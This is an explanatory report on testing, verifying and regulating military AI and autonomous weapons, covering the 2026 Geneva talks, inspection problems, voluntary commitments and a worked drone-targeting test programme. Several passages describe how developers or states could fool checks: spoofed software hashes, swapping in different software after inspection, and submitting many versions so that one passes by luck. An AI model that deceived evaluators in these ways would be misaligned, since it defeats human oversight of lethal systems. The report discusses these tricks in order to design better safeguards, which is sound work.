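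| Reliability | Error rates for identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with the test conditions stated |
| Limited effects | Trials at the edge of the permitted area and time, with wind and jamming, to see whether the weapon breaks off |
| Traceability | Investigators reconstruct simulated attacks using only the stored records |
| Explainability | Operators who see the system's reasons catch more of its mistakes than operators who do not |
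| Legal review | A dated review that names the software version, the test settings and the changes that would reopen it |
| Control of bias | Error rates for different groups of people, and the share of planted errors that trained operators catch |

Peru singled out the draft's provisions on automation bias as worth keeping. Training records alone would be weak evidence of compliance, because an operator can attend a course and still be unable to spot a wrong target.

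Predictability and reliability need separate tests. A drone that attacks every vehicle with a roof rack is predictable to anyone who knows that rule, but it is unreliable if half of those vehicles are civilian. A second drone might choose correctly in 97 of 100 attacks, with no pattern to its three mistakes. It is more reliable, but a commander cannot predict which attacks will be mistakes.

Officers could test for limited effects by drawing a boundary on a map before each of 60 flights with a dummy warhead. If 57 of the 60 simulated strikes fall inside the boundary, the success rate is 95 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 99 per cent, so as many as one strike in seven might fall outside in the long run. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the boundary, such as desert or a town.

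Delegates argued about how much predictability and reliability was enough. Singapore backed France and Australia in asking the chair to restore "adequately or sufficiently", according to a United Nations transcript. Those words would have spared states from having to promise perfection, but each state could still set its own standard. Two countries could measure the same 4 per cent error rate in the same drone and disagree about whether it was adequate, because one allows 5 per cent and the other only 1 per cent.

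The ICRC wanted two further limits that would make testing easier. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are triggered by their presence. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. Testers can collect pictures of tanks from every angle, but a camera could recognise the bus perfectly and still not reveal when it had stopped being a lawful target.

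### The November 2026 Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98 in its headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

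But the convention works by consensus, so one country's objection could stop a majority from opening negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico and the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

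Russia had set out its reasons in September. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions because the laws of war already apply to these weapons, and it thinks the weapons could reduce harm. It calls human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. A state could then choose a definition that its weapons already meet, and testing them against it would reveal little.

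Part of the dispute in November was over the verb "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument. The agreed replacement was "develop" according to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper citing a Swiss broadcaster, and "elaborate" according to the Los Angeles Times, a difference probably due to translation. Under either verb, the experts can draft detailed rules on testing, but no state has agreed in advance that the result will be a treaty.

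The group must report in 2028 and may recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call in October to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

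The campaigners care about legal force partly because it determines whether states have to take the more practical measures. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) urged the experts to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to one set of measures, so that those measures would become legal requirements too. If testing remains a recommendation, a government can skip it without breaking any rule.

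### Why compliance is hard to verify

Compliance with even a binding treaty that restored all the deleted words would be difficult to check. An inspector can count missiles or measure a warhead, but two drones with identical airframes, cameras and explosives may differ in whether they wait for an operator to approve a target. Film of the strike would look the same either way. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack.

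The United States acknowledges in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, that under the American definition the same weapon can also change category depending on whether its crew picks the target. Inspectors applying this definition would have to know what the crew intended.

The expert group chose a definition that is easier to check. On the group's last day, Robert in den Bosch said that what matters is what a system "is capable of doing", not its purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. He added that telling a weapon to attack a class of targets, such as tanks in general, does not take it outside the definition, because the system still determines which ones to attack. Inspectors could examine a weapon's capabilities without reading anyone's orders. But the definition also covers many weapons that crews normally fire at a target they have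 chosen, which gives the weapons' owners another reason to resist inspection.

Capability can also be hard to see. Many autonomous machines need software that detects people in order to avoid them. A weapon that attacks people could use the same detector, with a small change to what happens after a detection. Inspectors who found a person detector on a drone would not have proof of a violation, and removing it might make the drone more dangerous.

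Software updates cause a further problem. Inspectors could record a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the approved software's file. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the hash, so inspectors could detect a change, but they couldn't tell from the hash whether somebody had corrected a spelling mistake or added a new type of target. A weapon could also display the old hash while running different software, and inspectors would miss this unless they could read its memory directly.

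Random inspections would help only for a short time. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and has loaded forbidden software on 50 of them. Inspectors who thoroughly examine 60 drones chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. But the army could load the software on all 1,000 drones the night after the inspectors leave.

Test data would give a better idea of how a weapon behaves, but states have good reasons to keep it secret. An enemy who learned that a drone fails to recognise tanks under wet netting would know to buy netting. Test pictures also have to stay hidden from developers to remain an independent check. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the report does not require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Other states with weapons industries would probably insist on the same.

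As a partial solution, inspectors could bring a sealed set of test scenarios and let the owner run the weapon's software on it in a secure room. Only the software's hash and the number of errors of each type would leave the room. Other states would learn how well that version performed without seeing its code, and could later ask to compare its hash with those of weapons in the field. The owner might still submit an unusually cautious version and load another in wartime. The error counts would also reveal some weaknesses, so rivals might accept such a test only for a narrow claim, such as that a drone does not attack ambulances.

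Checks after an incident may be more realistic. If weapons store what their sensors recorded, which software version was running and who authorised the attack, investigators could examine a suspicious strike without inspecting an entire arsenal. This would require traceability, which the September text no longer includes, and a government willing to hand over records that may incriminate its own officers.

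### The model practices of December 2024

Experts from rival countries have found it easier to agree on what good testing looks like. In December 2024 American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a white paper after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a summary, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which lists 22 practices. The main ones are:

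- Test under conditions as close as possible to those of real use, ideally with real-world data, and include harsh conditions and rare cases.
- Build testing into the design from the beginning and continue it throughout the system's life.
- State when simulation will replace live tests and how testers will check that the simulation is valid, especially if an enemy will try to deceive the system.
- Test the whole system and the people who use it, as well as the separate parts.
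- Pay special attention to the known weaknesses of language models.
- Design the tests so that lawyers can judge whether the system complies with the law.
- Look for new hazards before moving a system to a different setting.
- Identify possible catastrophic errors, particularly in strategic command and control, and plan how to prevent, detect and correct them.
- Tell everyone with a stake in the system how it performed, and publish parts of the testing process.
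- Consider common standards for investigating serious incidents.
- Use caution until states have more experience with these systems.

The Geneva definition covers only systems that can themselves engage a target, while the model practices also cover decision tools such as Maven.

The practices would have addressed some of the gaps in Patriot's testing, but they contain no numbers. "As close as possible" could mean a month of trials in the intended region or an afternoon on the nearest range, depending on the budget. Two armies could follow all 22 practices while one accepted ten times as many wrong identifications as the other.

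The agreement does not bind any government. The participants in the dialogue were academics and former officials, and no state signed it. On the most contentious matters, such as a role for the United Nations and which practices might go into a binding agreement, the experts asked governments only to "consider" what to do.

Such a document may have little influence. The experts recommended caution and wanted states to publish parts of their testing, but in 2026 the Pentagon put speed first and closed its test reports to the public. Diplomats can still use the white paper when a Chinese or American delegate calls realistic testing impractical, because it shows that experts from both countries endorsed such testing.

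### Voluntary commitments by governments

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. Under the principle of reliability, every AI application should have a well-defined use, and members should test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. Another is explainability and traceability. The United States and its allies had therefore accepted among themselves three of the four ideas that the Geneva text later dropped.

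The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states agreed that military AI should undergo rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and that states should monitor systems that keep learning to check that critical safety features have not got worse. This monitoring resembles the regression testing in the Pentagon's directive. The declaration also covers training and legal reviews.

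A third set of commitments comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles that included robust testing and training. Neither the United States nor China signed. Both documents covered much besides testing, so the drop in signatures does not show that governments have turned against it.

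| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it asks of testing | Covers decision tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements (2026) | The convention's parties, by consensus | Measures to reduce risk, and effects that people can understand | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | NATO members | Testing within a defined use, throughout the system's life | Yes |
| Political declaration (2023) | More than 50 states | The same, plus monitoring of systems that keep learning | Yes |
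| REAIM (2026) | 35 states | Robust testing and training | Yes |
| Model practices (2024) | Individual experts | The most detailed list, including language models | Yes |

None of these sets a pass mark or gives outsiders a right to inspect. A state can endorse all of them without changing how it tests any weapon, and other states would find it hard to tell.

A short annual report on testing would make the promises easier to check without revealing secrets. Each state could report how many AI systems it fielded that year, how many of them independent testers examined, how many were tried in the kind of place where troops would use them, and how many updates led to a retest. If a government reported 40 new systems, 12 independent evaluations and no retests after 300 updates, other governments and its own parliament would know what to ask about, although the figures would not show whether a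 particular drone is safe.

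## A reworked test programme, step by step

Annual totals would show how much testing a government does, but commanders and the public also need evidence about a specific system in a specific use. Suppose an army wants to use a decision tool on a small reconnaissance drone in daylight, from April to October, over farmland and villages. The software searches the drone's video for military vehicles and proposes each one to an operator on the ground. If the operator accepts, the vehicle's coordinates go to an artillery unit.

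The test programme for this function combines published proposals, and no armed force is known to run all of it. Its main sources are the Pentagon's AI testing manual and three American reform reports: the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) and GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing. The thresholds are illustrative, and a few steps, such as consulting civilians, go beyond what the three reports recommend.

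### From concern to claim

The National Academies quote a description of testing as the activity that "produces the evidence that completes the needed assurance arguments". Before testers can produce that evidence, someone has to turn each concern into a claim that a test could refute:

| Concern | Claim | Measure and threshold | Test | Independent checker | Published result | Approval expires when |
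|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians may die by mistake | The software rarely proposes civilian vehicles | Under 1% of civilian vehicles proposed | 773 unseen vehicles, at most 3 failures | Operational test agency | Trials and failures | Developers retrain the model or change the camera |
| Operators may approve anything | Operators catch the software's mistakes | At least 90% of wrong proposals rejected | Mistakes hidden in full shifts | Researchers from outside the army | Average and worst operator | The display changes or the workload rises |
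| Errors may fall on one community | No district has a high error rate | Under 2% of civilian vehicles proposed in each district | 149 vehicles per district, no failures | Specialists on the region | Result for each district | The drone moves to a new region |
| The software may be unpredictable | It stops making proposals outside its operating conditions | Stops at least 95% of the time | 59 flights in snow, fog or darkness, no failures | Operational test agency | Pass or fail | The software changes |
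| An enemy may deceive it | Known tricks rarely make it propose civilian vehicles | Under 5% of attempts succeed | 59 attempts, no successes | Red team from another command | Pass or fail, without the tricks | A new trick appears or six months pass |
| Nobody may answer for a death | Records show who approved what | At least 90% of mock incidents reconstructed | 29 mock incidents, no failures | Inspector general | Result, plus the number of real incidents | The recording system changes |
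| The army may hide failures | Every planned test appears in a report | 100% | Comparison of plans with reports | Parliament's or Congress's auditors | List of tests, including unfinished ones | A new version enters testing |
| Troops may go without a useful tool | Crews find more military vehicles with it | At least 10 percentage points more | The same flights with and without the software | Operational test agency | Both detection rates | The army adopts a better alternative |
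| Machines should have no part in choosing targets | None | None | None | Elected representatives decide | Objections that no test addressed | Does not apply |

The error threshold is set in wrong proposals per civilian vehicle because precision would change with the share of military vehicles in the traffic. A developer could meet that threshold with software that proposed nothing, so crews must also find more military vehicles with the software than without it. The army should always publish both figures together.

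The last row has no test because no error rate would answer the objection. Officials might still use good results on the other tests against people who hold it, by arguing that everyone should accept a thoroughly tested weapon. The programme can make this harder by having elected representatives decide whether to allow the use at all before there are any results to show them, and by naming in the public summary the objections that the tests did not address. Critics who helped choose the tests could publish their disagreement alongside the summary. Some groups would still refuse to take part, reasonably concerned that their presence would lend the weapon credibility.

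### How many trials a claim needs

The smallest possible test allows no failures. If the software is right about a share *R* of civilian vehicles, the chance that it gets *n* independent vehicles right in a row is *R*ⁿ. Testers want that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence they require, so that software which falls just short of the requirement will seldom pass. The number of trials is then:

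*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95 per cent confidence that the software is right at least 99 per cent of the time, the formula gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 298.1, which testers round up to 299. The number grows roughly in proportion as the permitted failure rate shrinks:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence | A use it might justify |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Demonstrations with no live weapons |
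| 5% | 59 | Sorting recorded video for analysts |
| 1% | 299 | Proposing vehicles to an operator who has a second source |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Proposing vehicles to an operator who has only the drone's video |

Scaling tests to risk in this way partly answers the objection that testing takes too long. If testers can stage 30 vehicles a day, 59 trials take two days, 299 take ten and 2,995 take a hundred. The army could start using the software to sort video within the first week and add more dangerous uses as the evidence grows. The Department of Defense manual also ties the scope of testing to a risk assessment. John Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2025 that hurrying AI into service to beat China was itself risky. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he expected troops to find out in battle that some systems did not work, while the enemy was trying to counter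 them.

A test that allows no failures is quick but often rejects good software. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and the software wrongly proposes only 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles. It still has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials, and so failing the test. If testers plan 773 trials and allow up to three failures, they get the same protection against bad software, but this software passes about 93 per cent of the time. The army therefore chose the longer test for its most important claim. Testers have to make this choice before they begin, because switching to the longer test after an early failure would give bad software a second chance to pass.

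Testing the software and its operators separately can also save a lot of time. Suppose the army wants operators to approve fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles. It could run 2,995 vehicles past the software and a crew together. Or it could show that the software proposes fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and that operators accept fewer than 10 per cent of those wrong proposals. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.1 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in both results at once, testers can require 97.5 per cent for each. That takes 368 vehicles for the software and 36 wrong proposals for the operators, or 404 trials in total.

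The shortcut works only if operators catch the software's real mistakes as often as they catch the planted ones. If testers plant obvious errors, such as a red sports car labelled as a tank, the test will overstate how well operators catch mistakes. The 36 proposals should come from mistakes the software made on earlier flights, because those mistakes are likely to include vehicles that fool people too.

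### Which trials count

The formula counts only independent trials. Like simulated scenes that differ only in light or camera angle, video frames of the same vehicle tend to be right or wrong together. If testers take *m* frames of each vehicle, *n* frames in all, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how closely results for the same vehicle agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). With 50 tractors, 60 frames of each and a *ρ* of 0.8, the 3,000 frames are worth about 62 independent trials. If the software makes no mistakes, testers can claim an error rate below about 5 per cent. Treating every frame as independent would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, which the data don't support. Testers can estimate *ρ* from earlier flights on which the software made mistakes.

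Trials must also resemble the mission. Suppose the software wrongly proposes as targets 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles in open fields and 3 per cent in villages, where walls and trees hide parts of them. If 90 per cent of the test vehicles are in fields, the overall error rate is about 0.5 per cent and the software seems to pass. On a mission where half the vehicles are in villages, the rate is 1.6 per cent. More trials with the same mix of locations would make the 0.5 per cent estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for that mission.

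Simulation can reduce the number of live runs needed if testers check the simulator against live results. They fly a set of live runs, recreate each one in the simulator and note where the two results differ. They then run the simulator thousands more times and correct its average by the average difference between the paired results. To measure a detection rate of about 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, testers would need about 385 live runs without a simulator. If live and simulated results disagree in only 4 per cent of pairs, equally often in each direction, about 180 live runs and 10,000 simulated ones give the same margin.

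Army test officials told GAO that digital models of their vehicle ranges let them run far more repetitions than a physical range allows, and test in weather that is not present on the day. This helps them find faults, but results from simulated fog that nobody has compared with real fog are weak evidence of how the software will behave in real fog. The 180 pairs would also be too few to check whether the simulator reproduces mistakes that happen once in 1,000 cases, so simulated successes cannot simply count towards the 2,995.

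### Who sets the criteria

Before anyone collects test data, the army asks operators what they need from the software and lawyers which vehicles count as military objectives. It also asks people who know the region what the software might confuse. Farmers could say that a combine harvester's long unloading pipe can look like a gun from above, and that harvesters travel in convoys in August. Ambulance drivers could say that some villages use unmarked minibuses. Neither group would need to see the software or its results. If the enemy holds the region, refugees and aid organisations could advise instead, although their knowledge may be out of date.

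Project Maven had no formal performance requirements and took a narrower approach. According to the National Academies, the Maven team accepted a model after laboratory tests and trial flights, once the team and the users agreed that it performed adequately compared with existing non-AI methods. This was fast, and the comparison was sensible. But both the team and the users wanted the tool, and neither represented the people it might misidentify.

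The National Academies acknowledge that such loose requirements can leave a gap between what a contract specifies and what users need, and recommend that developers, users and testers talk constantly to close it. They also warn that officials can make the opposite mistake and reject software that did better than expected overall because it missed one narrow requirement.

CNAS wants officials to turn principles such as "equitability" into figures that testers can assess. The district test in the table is one attempt to do this. It cannot prove that the software treats every district equally, since a district with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and another with 1.9 per cent could both pass. Detecting a difference that small would take many more vehicles than the 149 per district that the programme allows, so the army settles for a maximum error rate in each district.

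Testers join at the same time, while the army is still writing the contract. They usually join later. GAO examined eight American weapon programmes, and officials from nearly half had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the plan for buying and developing the weapon. Air Force test officials said that getting data and models from the contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. That delay comes from the negotiations rather than from testing. CNAS also wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers and users do not encounter "hidden AI" later.

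### Hidden data and real operators

Testers keep the 773 civilian vehicles secret from the developer. In the Department of Defense manual, the programme manager appoints a "trusted agent", together with the test organisations, to help maintain the test data. In the drone programme, this person would report only to the testers, because the programme manager wants the software to pass. Under the manual, the independent data should also grow over time, which lets testers add any vehicle that has caused trouble in service.

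A company can game the test even if the data is secret. Software exactly on the 1 per cent limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a company submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh data, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck. If testers reuse the same data, the company can learn from each score what the data probably contains. The programme therefore allows three attempts, uses new vehicles for each and publishes the number of attempts with the result.

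The operators' trial uses ordinary soldiers on full shifts, with normal radio traffic and other work to do. The published result includes the worst operator's score as well as the average, because an average can hide one person who does badly. Suppose 20 operators each face ten hidden mistakes and together catch 190 of the 200, or 95 per cent. If nobody missed more than one, the army can be fairly comfortable with the result. But if one operator missed eight, that person accepts most of what the software proposes and needs more training or a different job. The army also needs to find out how many others like this are in its units.

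### Limited fielding

A system that passes goes to one brigade for three months. Artillery may fire at a vehicle the system proposes as a target only if a second source, such as another drone or an observer, confirms what it is. The brigade gets a useful tool early, and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

The National Academies recommend placing AI testing experts in operational units, and one of them could work with this brigade. Testers who live with a unit may come to share its enthusiasm for the tool, so in the drone programme they would send their data straight to the test agency. The agency would also have its own budget. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that their testers rely on weapon programmes for money to buy digital tools. A programme short of funds can therefore weaken its own tests without intending to.

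During these three months, testers can also run the software silently in other brigades, where it records what it would have proposed but shows the operators nothing. Comparing these proposals with what the crews found by themselves adds thousands of realistic cases at no risk to civilians, provided someone later establishes what the vehicles were.

### What Ukraine's combat data records

An army can send developers large amounts of combat data during a war, as Ukraine has done. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames of battlefield video. They come mainly from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. In September 2026 Ukraine opened the platform to Britain, and the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen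 companies to propose uses for it.

New data appears to arrive continuously. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described datasets that Ukraine keeps updating, with millions of images from tens of thousands of combat flights. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to a related platform, Brave1 Dataroom. The platform supplies ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather, at different times of day and from different sensors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Development of interceptor drones*. A company whose interceptor fails against drones at dusk can therefore look for more images taken at dusk.

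That variety would help the imagined drone programme, whose results also depend on season and terrain. But the published accounts of the Ukrainian platforms concentrate on finding military objects. Those listed for Avengers AI Labs include tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and several types of drone. None of the accounts mentions civilian vehicles, false identifications, proposals that operators rejected, civilian harm, or data kept back from companies for independent tests. Ukraine may keep such records elsewhere, and a country fighting an invasion has understandable reasons to concentrate on finding the enemy. The defence ministry says that real data can make recognition software more accurate, but the accounts give no error rates from before and after its use.

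A monitoring system that doesn't record rejected proposals can make software look better than it is. For example, the drone function might make 1,000 proposals in a month, of which 800 are correct. If operators reject 180 of the 200 wrong ones and the army stores only the 820 they accept, the software appears to be right almost 98 per cent of the time, although its real precision is 80 per cent. Developers would also lose the 180 rejected images, which are the best material for training the software not to mistake other objects for military vehicles.

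### Monitoring, incident reports and expiry

The drone function would therefore record every proposal, with the image, the software version, the operator's decision and the time taken to decide. Software can store most of this automatically, but somebody has to study later imagery or visit the site to find out whether an accepted proposal was correct.

Checking a random sample keeps the work manageable. Suppose investigators examine 300 accepted proposals every three months and raise the alarm if seven or more were wrong. If the true share of wrong approvals is 1 per cent, the alarm sounds by chance in about 3 per cent of quarters. If the share rises to 3 per cent, it sounds in about 80 per cent of quarters. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for much longer, so the army also needs reports of individual mistakes.

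Operators, other soldiers, local residents and aid workers could report an incident, and someone outside the brigade would decide whether to investigate. Near misses would also count, because an operator who stops an attack on a bus at the last moment has found the same software fault as one who fails to stop it. Operators will report such cases only if they do not expect to be punished for an honest mistake, so investigators would keep questions about the software separate from any disciplinary case.

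Every approval expires. The simplest limit is a fixed time, such as 12 months, but an approval can also lapse after a certain amount of use, perhaps 10,000 proposals, or when one of the events in the table occurs. The drone programme uses whichever comes first, because a brigade in heavy fighting might use the software more in a month than another does in a year. Automatic expiry also means that the army must produce new evidence to keep using a system, rather than a critic having to persuade the army to stop using an outdated one.

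If an approval lapsed during a battle, a named commander could extend it for 30 days, giving a written reason that would go into the next public summary. If an update caused the lapse, the brigade could return to the last approved version.

The amount of retesting depends on what has changed. After a correction to a menu, a computer can replay stored flights overnight and confirm that every proposal stays the same. A retrained model requires testing on a new set of hidden vehicles, and a move to winter conditions requires new live flights. The replay also has to run after changes that developers consider harmless, because it is the easiest way to check this.

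### Secrecy and publication

An army has good reason to hide its software's weaknesses. Even the approved operating conditions could help an enemy, who might move vehicles at night after reading that the function works only in daylight. The programme therefore gives different people different amounts of information.

Reviewers with security clearance would see everything, including the images the software got wrong. They could be legislative auditors, academics or testers from an allied country. An army could give them access in the way Ukraine gives British companies access to data for building weapons. According to Livingstone, the companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the underlying data, which Ukraine has anonymised and releases only after a delay.

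The public would get a short summary for each version, listing the claims, the number of trials and the number of failures. One might read, "773 civilian vehicles, two wrongly proposed, first attempt, approval expires in October." The fuller report could follow once the version has left service, unless the next version shares its weaknesses.

Testers can also prove that they did not change a secret plan after seeing the results. Before the first trial, they publish a hash of the plan. Any change to the file would change the hash. Cleared reviewers later compute the hash of the plan they are shown and check that it matches the published one. The public can then know that the thresholds were set before the trials without seeing the plan.

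The weakness of cleared review is that the public has to trust people who cannot explain their reasons. Reviewers would therefore need fixed terms, money from outside the programme and the right to state publicly that a summary is misleading. A law should require the summaries, because the Pentagon was able to take DOT&E's old reports off its public website without asking Congress.

### What three reform reports asked for

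The American reports support many of these steps, but each tackles a different part of the problem:

| | National Academies (2023) | CNAS (March 2025) | GAO (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in the Air Force and Space Force | AI and autonomous systems across the Pentagon | Weapon systems of all kinds |
| Main remedy | A senior official with authority over AI testing | Better measures, tools and contract terms | New rules in testing and acquisition policy |
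| Testers | Work with developers throughout a system's life | Keep revising the measures with programme offices | Help to write the acquisition strategy |
| Users | Help to set requirements and report back after fielding | Work alongside developers from an early stage | Sign agreements on giving continuous feedback |
| Simulation | More investment in digital test environments | Common tools that someone has validated | Digital twins for repeated testing |
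| Enemy attacks | Permanent, independent red teams | Shared models of threats | No specific recommendation |

All three want testing to start earlier and users to have more influence. The National Academies go furthest on organisation, finding that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. They also argue that AI testing should not have to wait for the aircraft that will carry the software, since testers can do much of the work beforehand. CNAS offers more practical help to a test team, including a review of safety rules for test flights. Those rules protect crews, so an uncrewed aircraft that endangers nobody could fly riskier tests sooner.

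The reports offer less to people outside the armed forces. The "users" in them are military personnel, and none of GAO's 13 recommendations or the National Academies' formal recommendations calls for consulting civilians or publishing results. An army could adopt them all, and the public would still have no way to check a claim about a particular drone.

### How the Pentagon replied to GAO

GAO sent its draft to the Pentagon in June 2025 and received written comments in November. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, but its response was less favourable than that sounds. Six of the seven were addressed to the Army and the Air Force. The Air Force said its existing policy already satisfied two of the three addressed to it, although GAO had already examined that policy and found it lacking.

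The officials responsible for Pentagon-wide testing policy partly agreed with three more recommendations. They thought requiring testers' input into acquisition strategies was sound, but said testing policy could not impose this until the office in charge of acquisition changed its own policy. That office had accepted GAO's recommendation to do so, which is the most important of the seven because the requirement for testers' input depends on it.

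The Navy partly agreed with two recommendations, saying it would wait for new Pentagon-wide rules on digital models. It rejected the written agreements with users because its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators when choosing what to test and under what conditions. GAO replied that this differs from getting continuous feedback during testing. GAO has the better argument, because sailors who help plan a test in January may find in June that a display confuses them, and the Navy's policy, as GAO describes it, gives them no agreed way to get it changed.

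The Pentagon also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late. The Pentagon also reasonably asked for estimates of the costs and savings. GAO agreed that the Pentagon needs to weigh costs but gave no figures. The National Academies expect AI testing to need much greater investment than earlier testing did, and observe that leaders commonly underestimate the money, time and skilled staff that such modernisation takes. They recommended that the Air Force work out how much investment is needed.

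Cost is a stronger objection when an army has only a few copies of a system, because testing the software costs about the same however many copies are in use. If the drone test programme cost $6 million, that would be $1,200 per drone for a fleet of 5,000 but $120,000 per drone for a fleet of 50. An army with a small fleet could share the trials with allies who fly the same version in similar places, or limit the software to sorting video, which needs far fewer trials.
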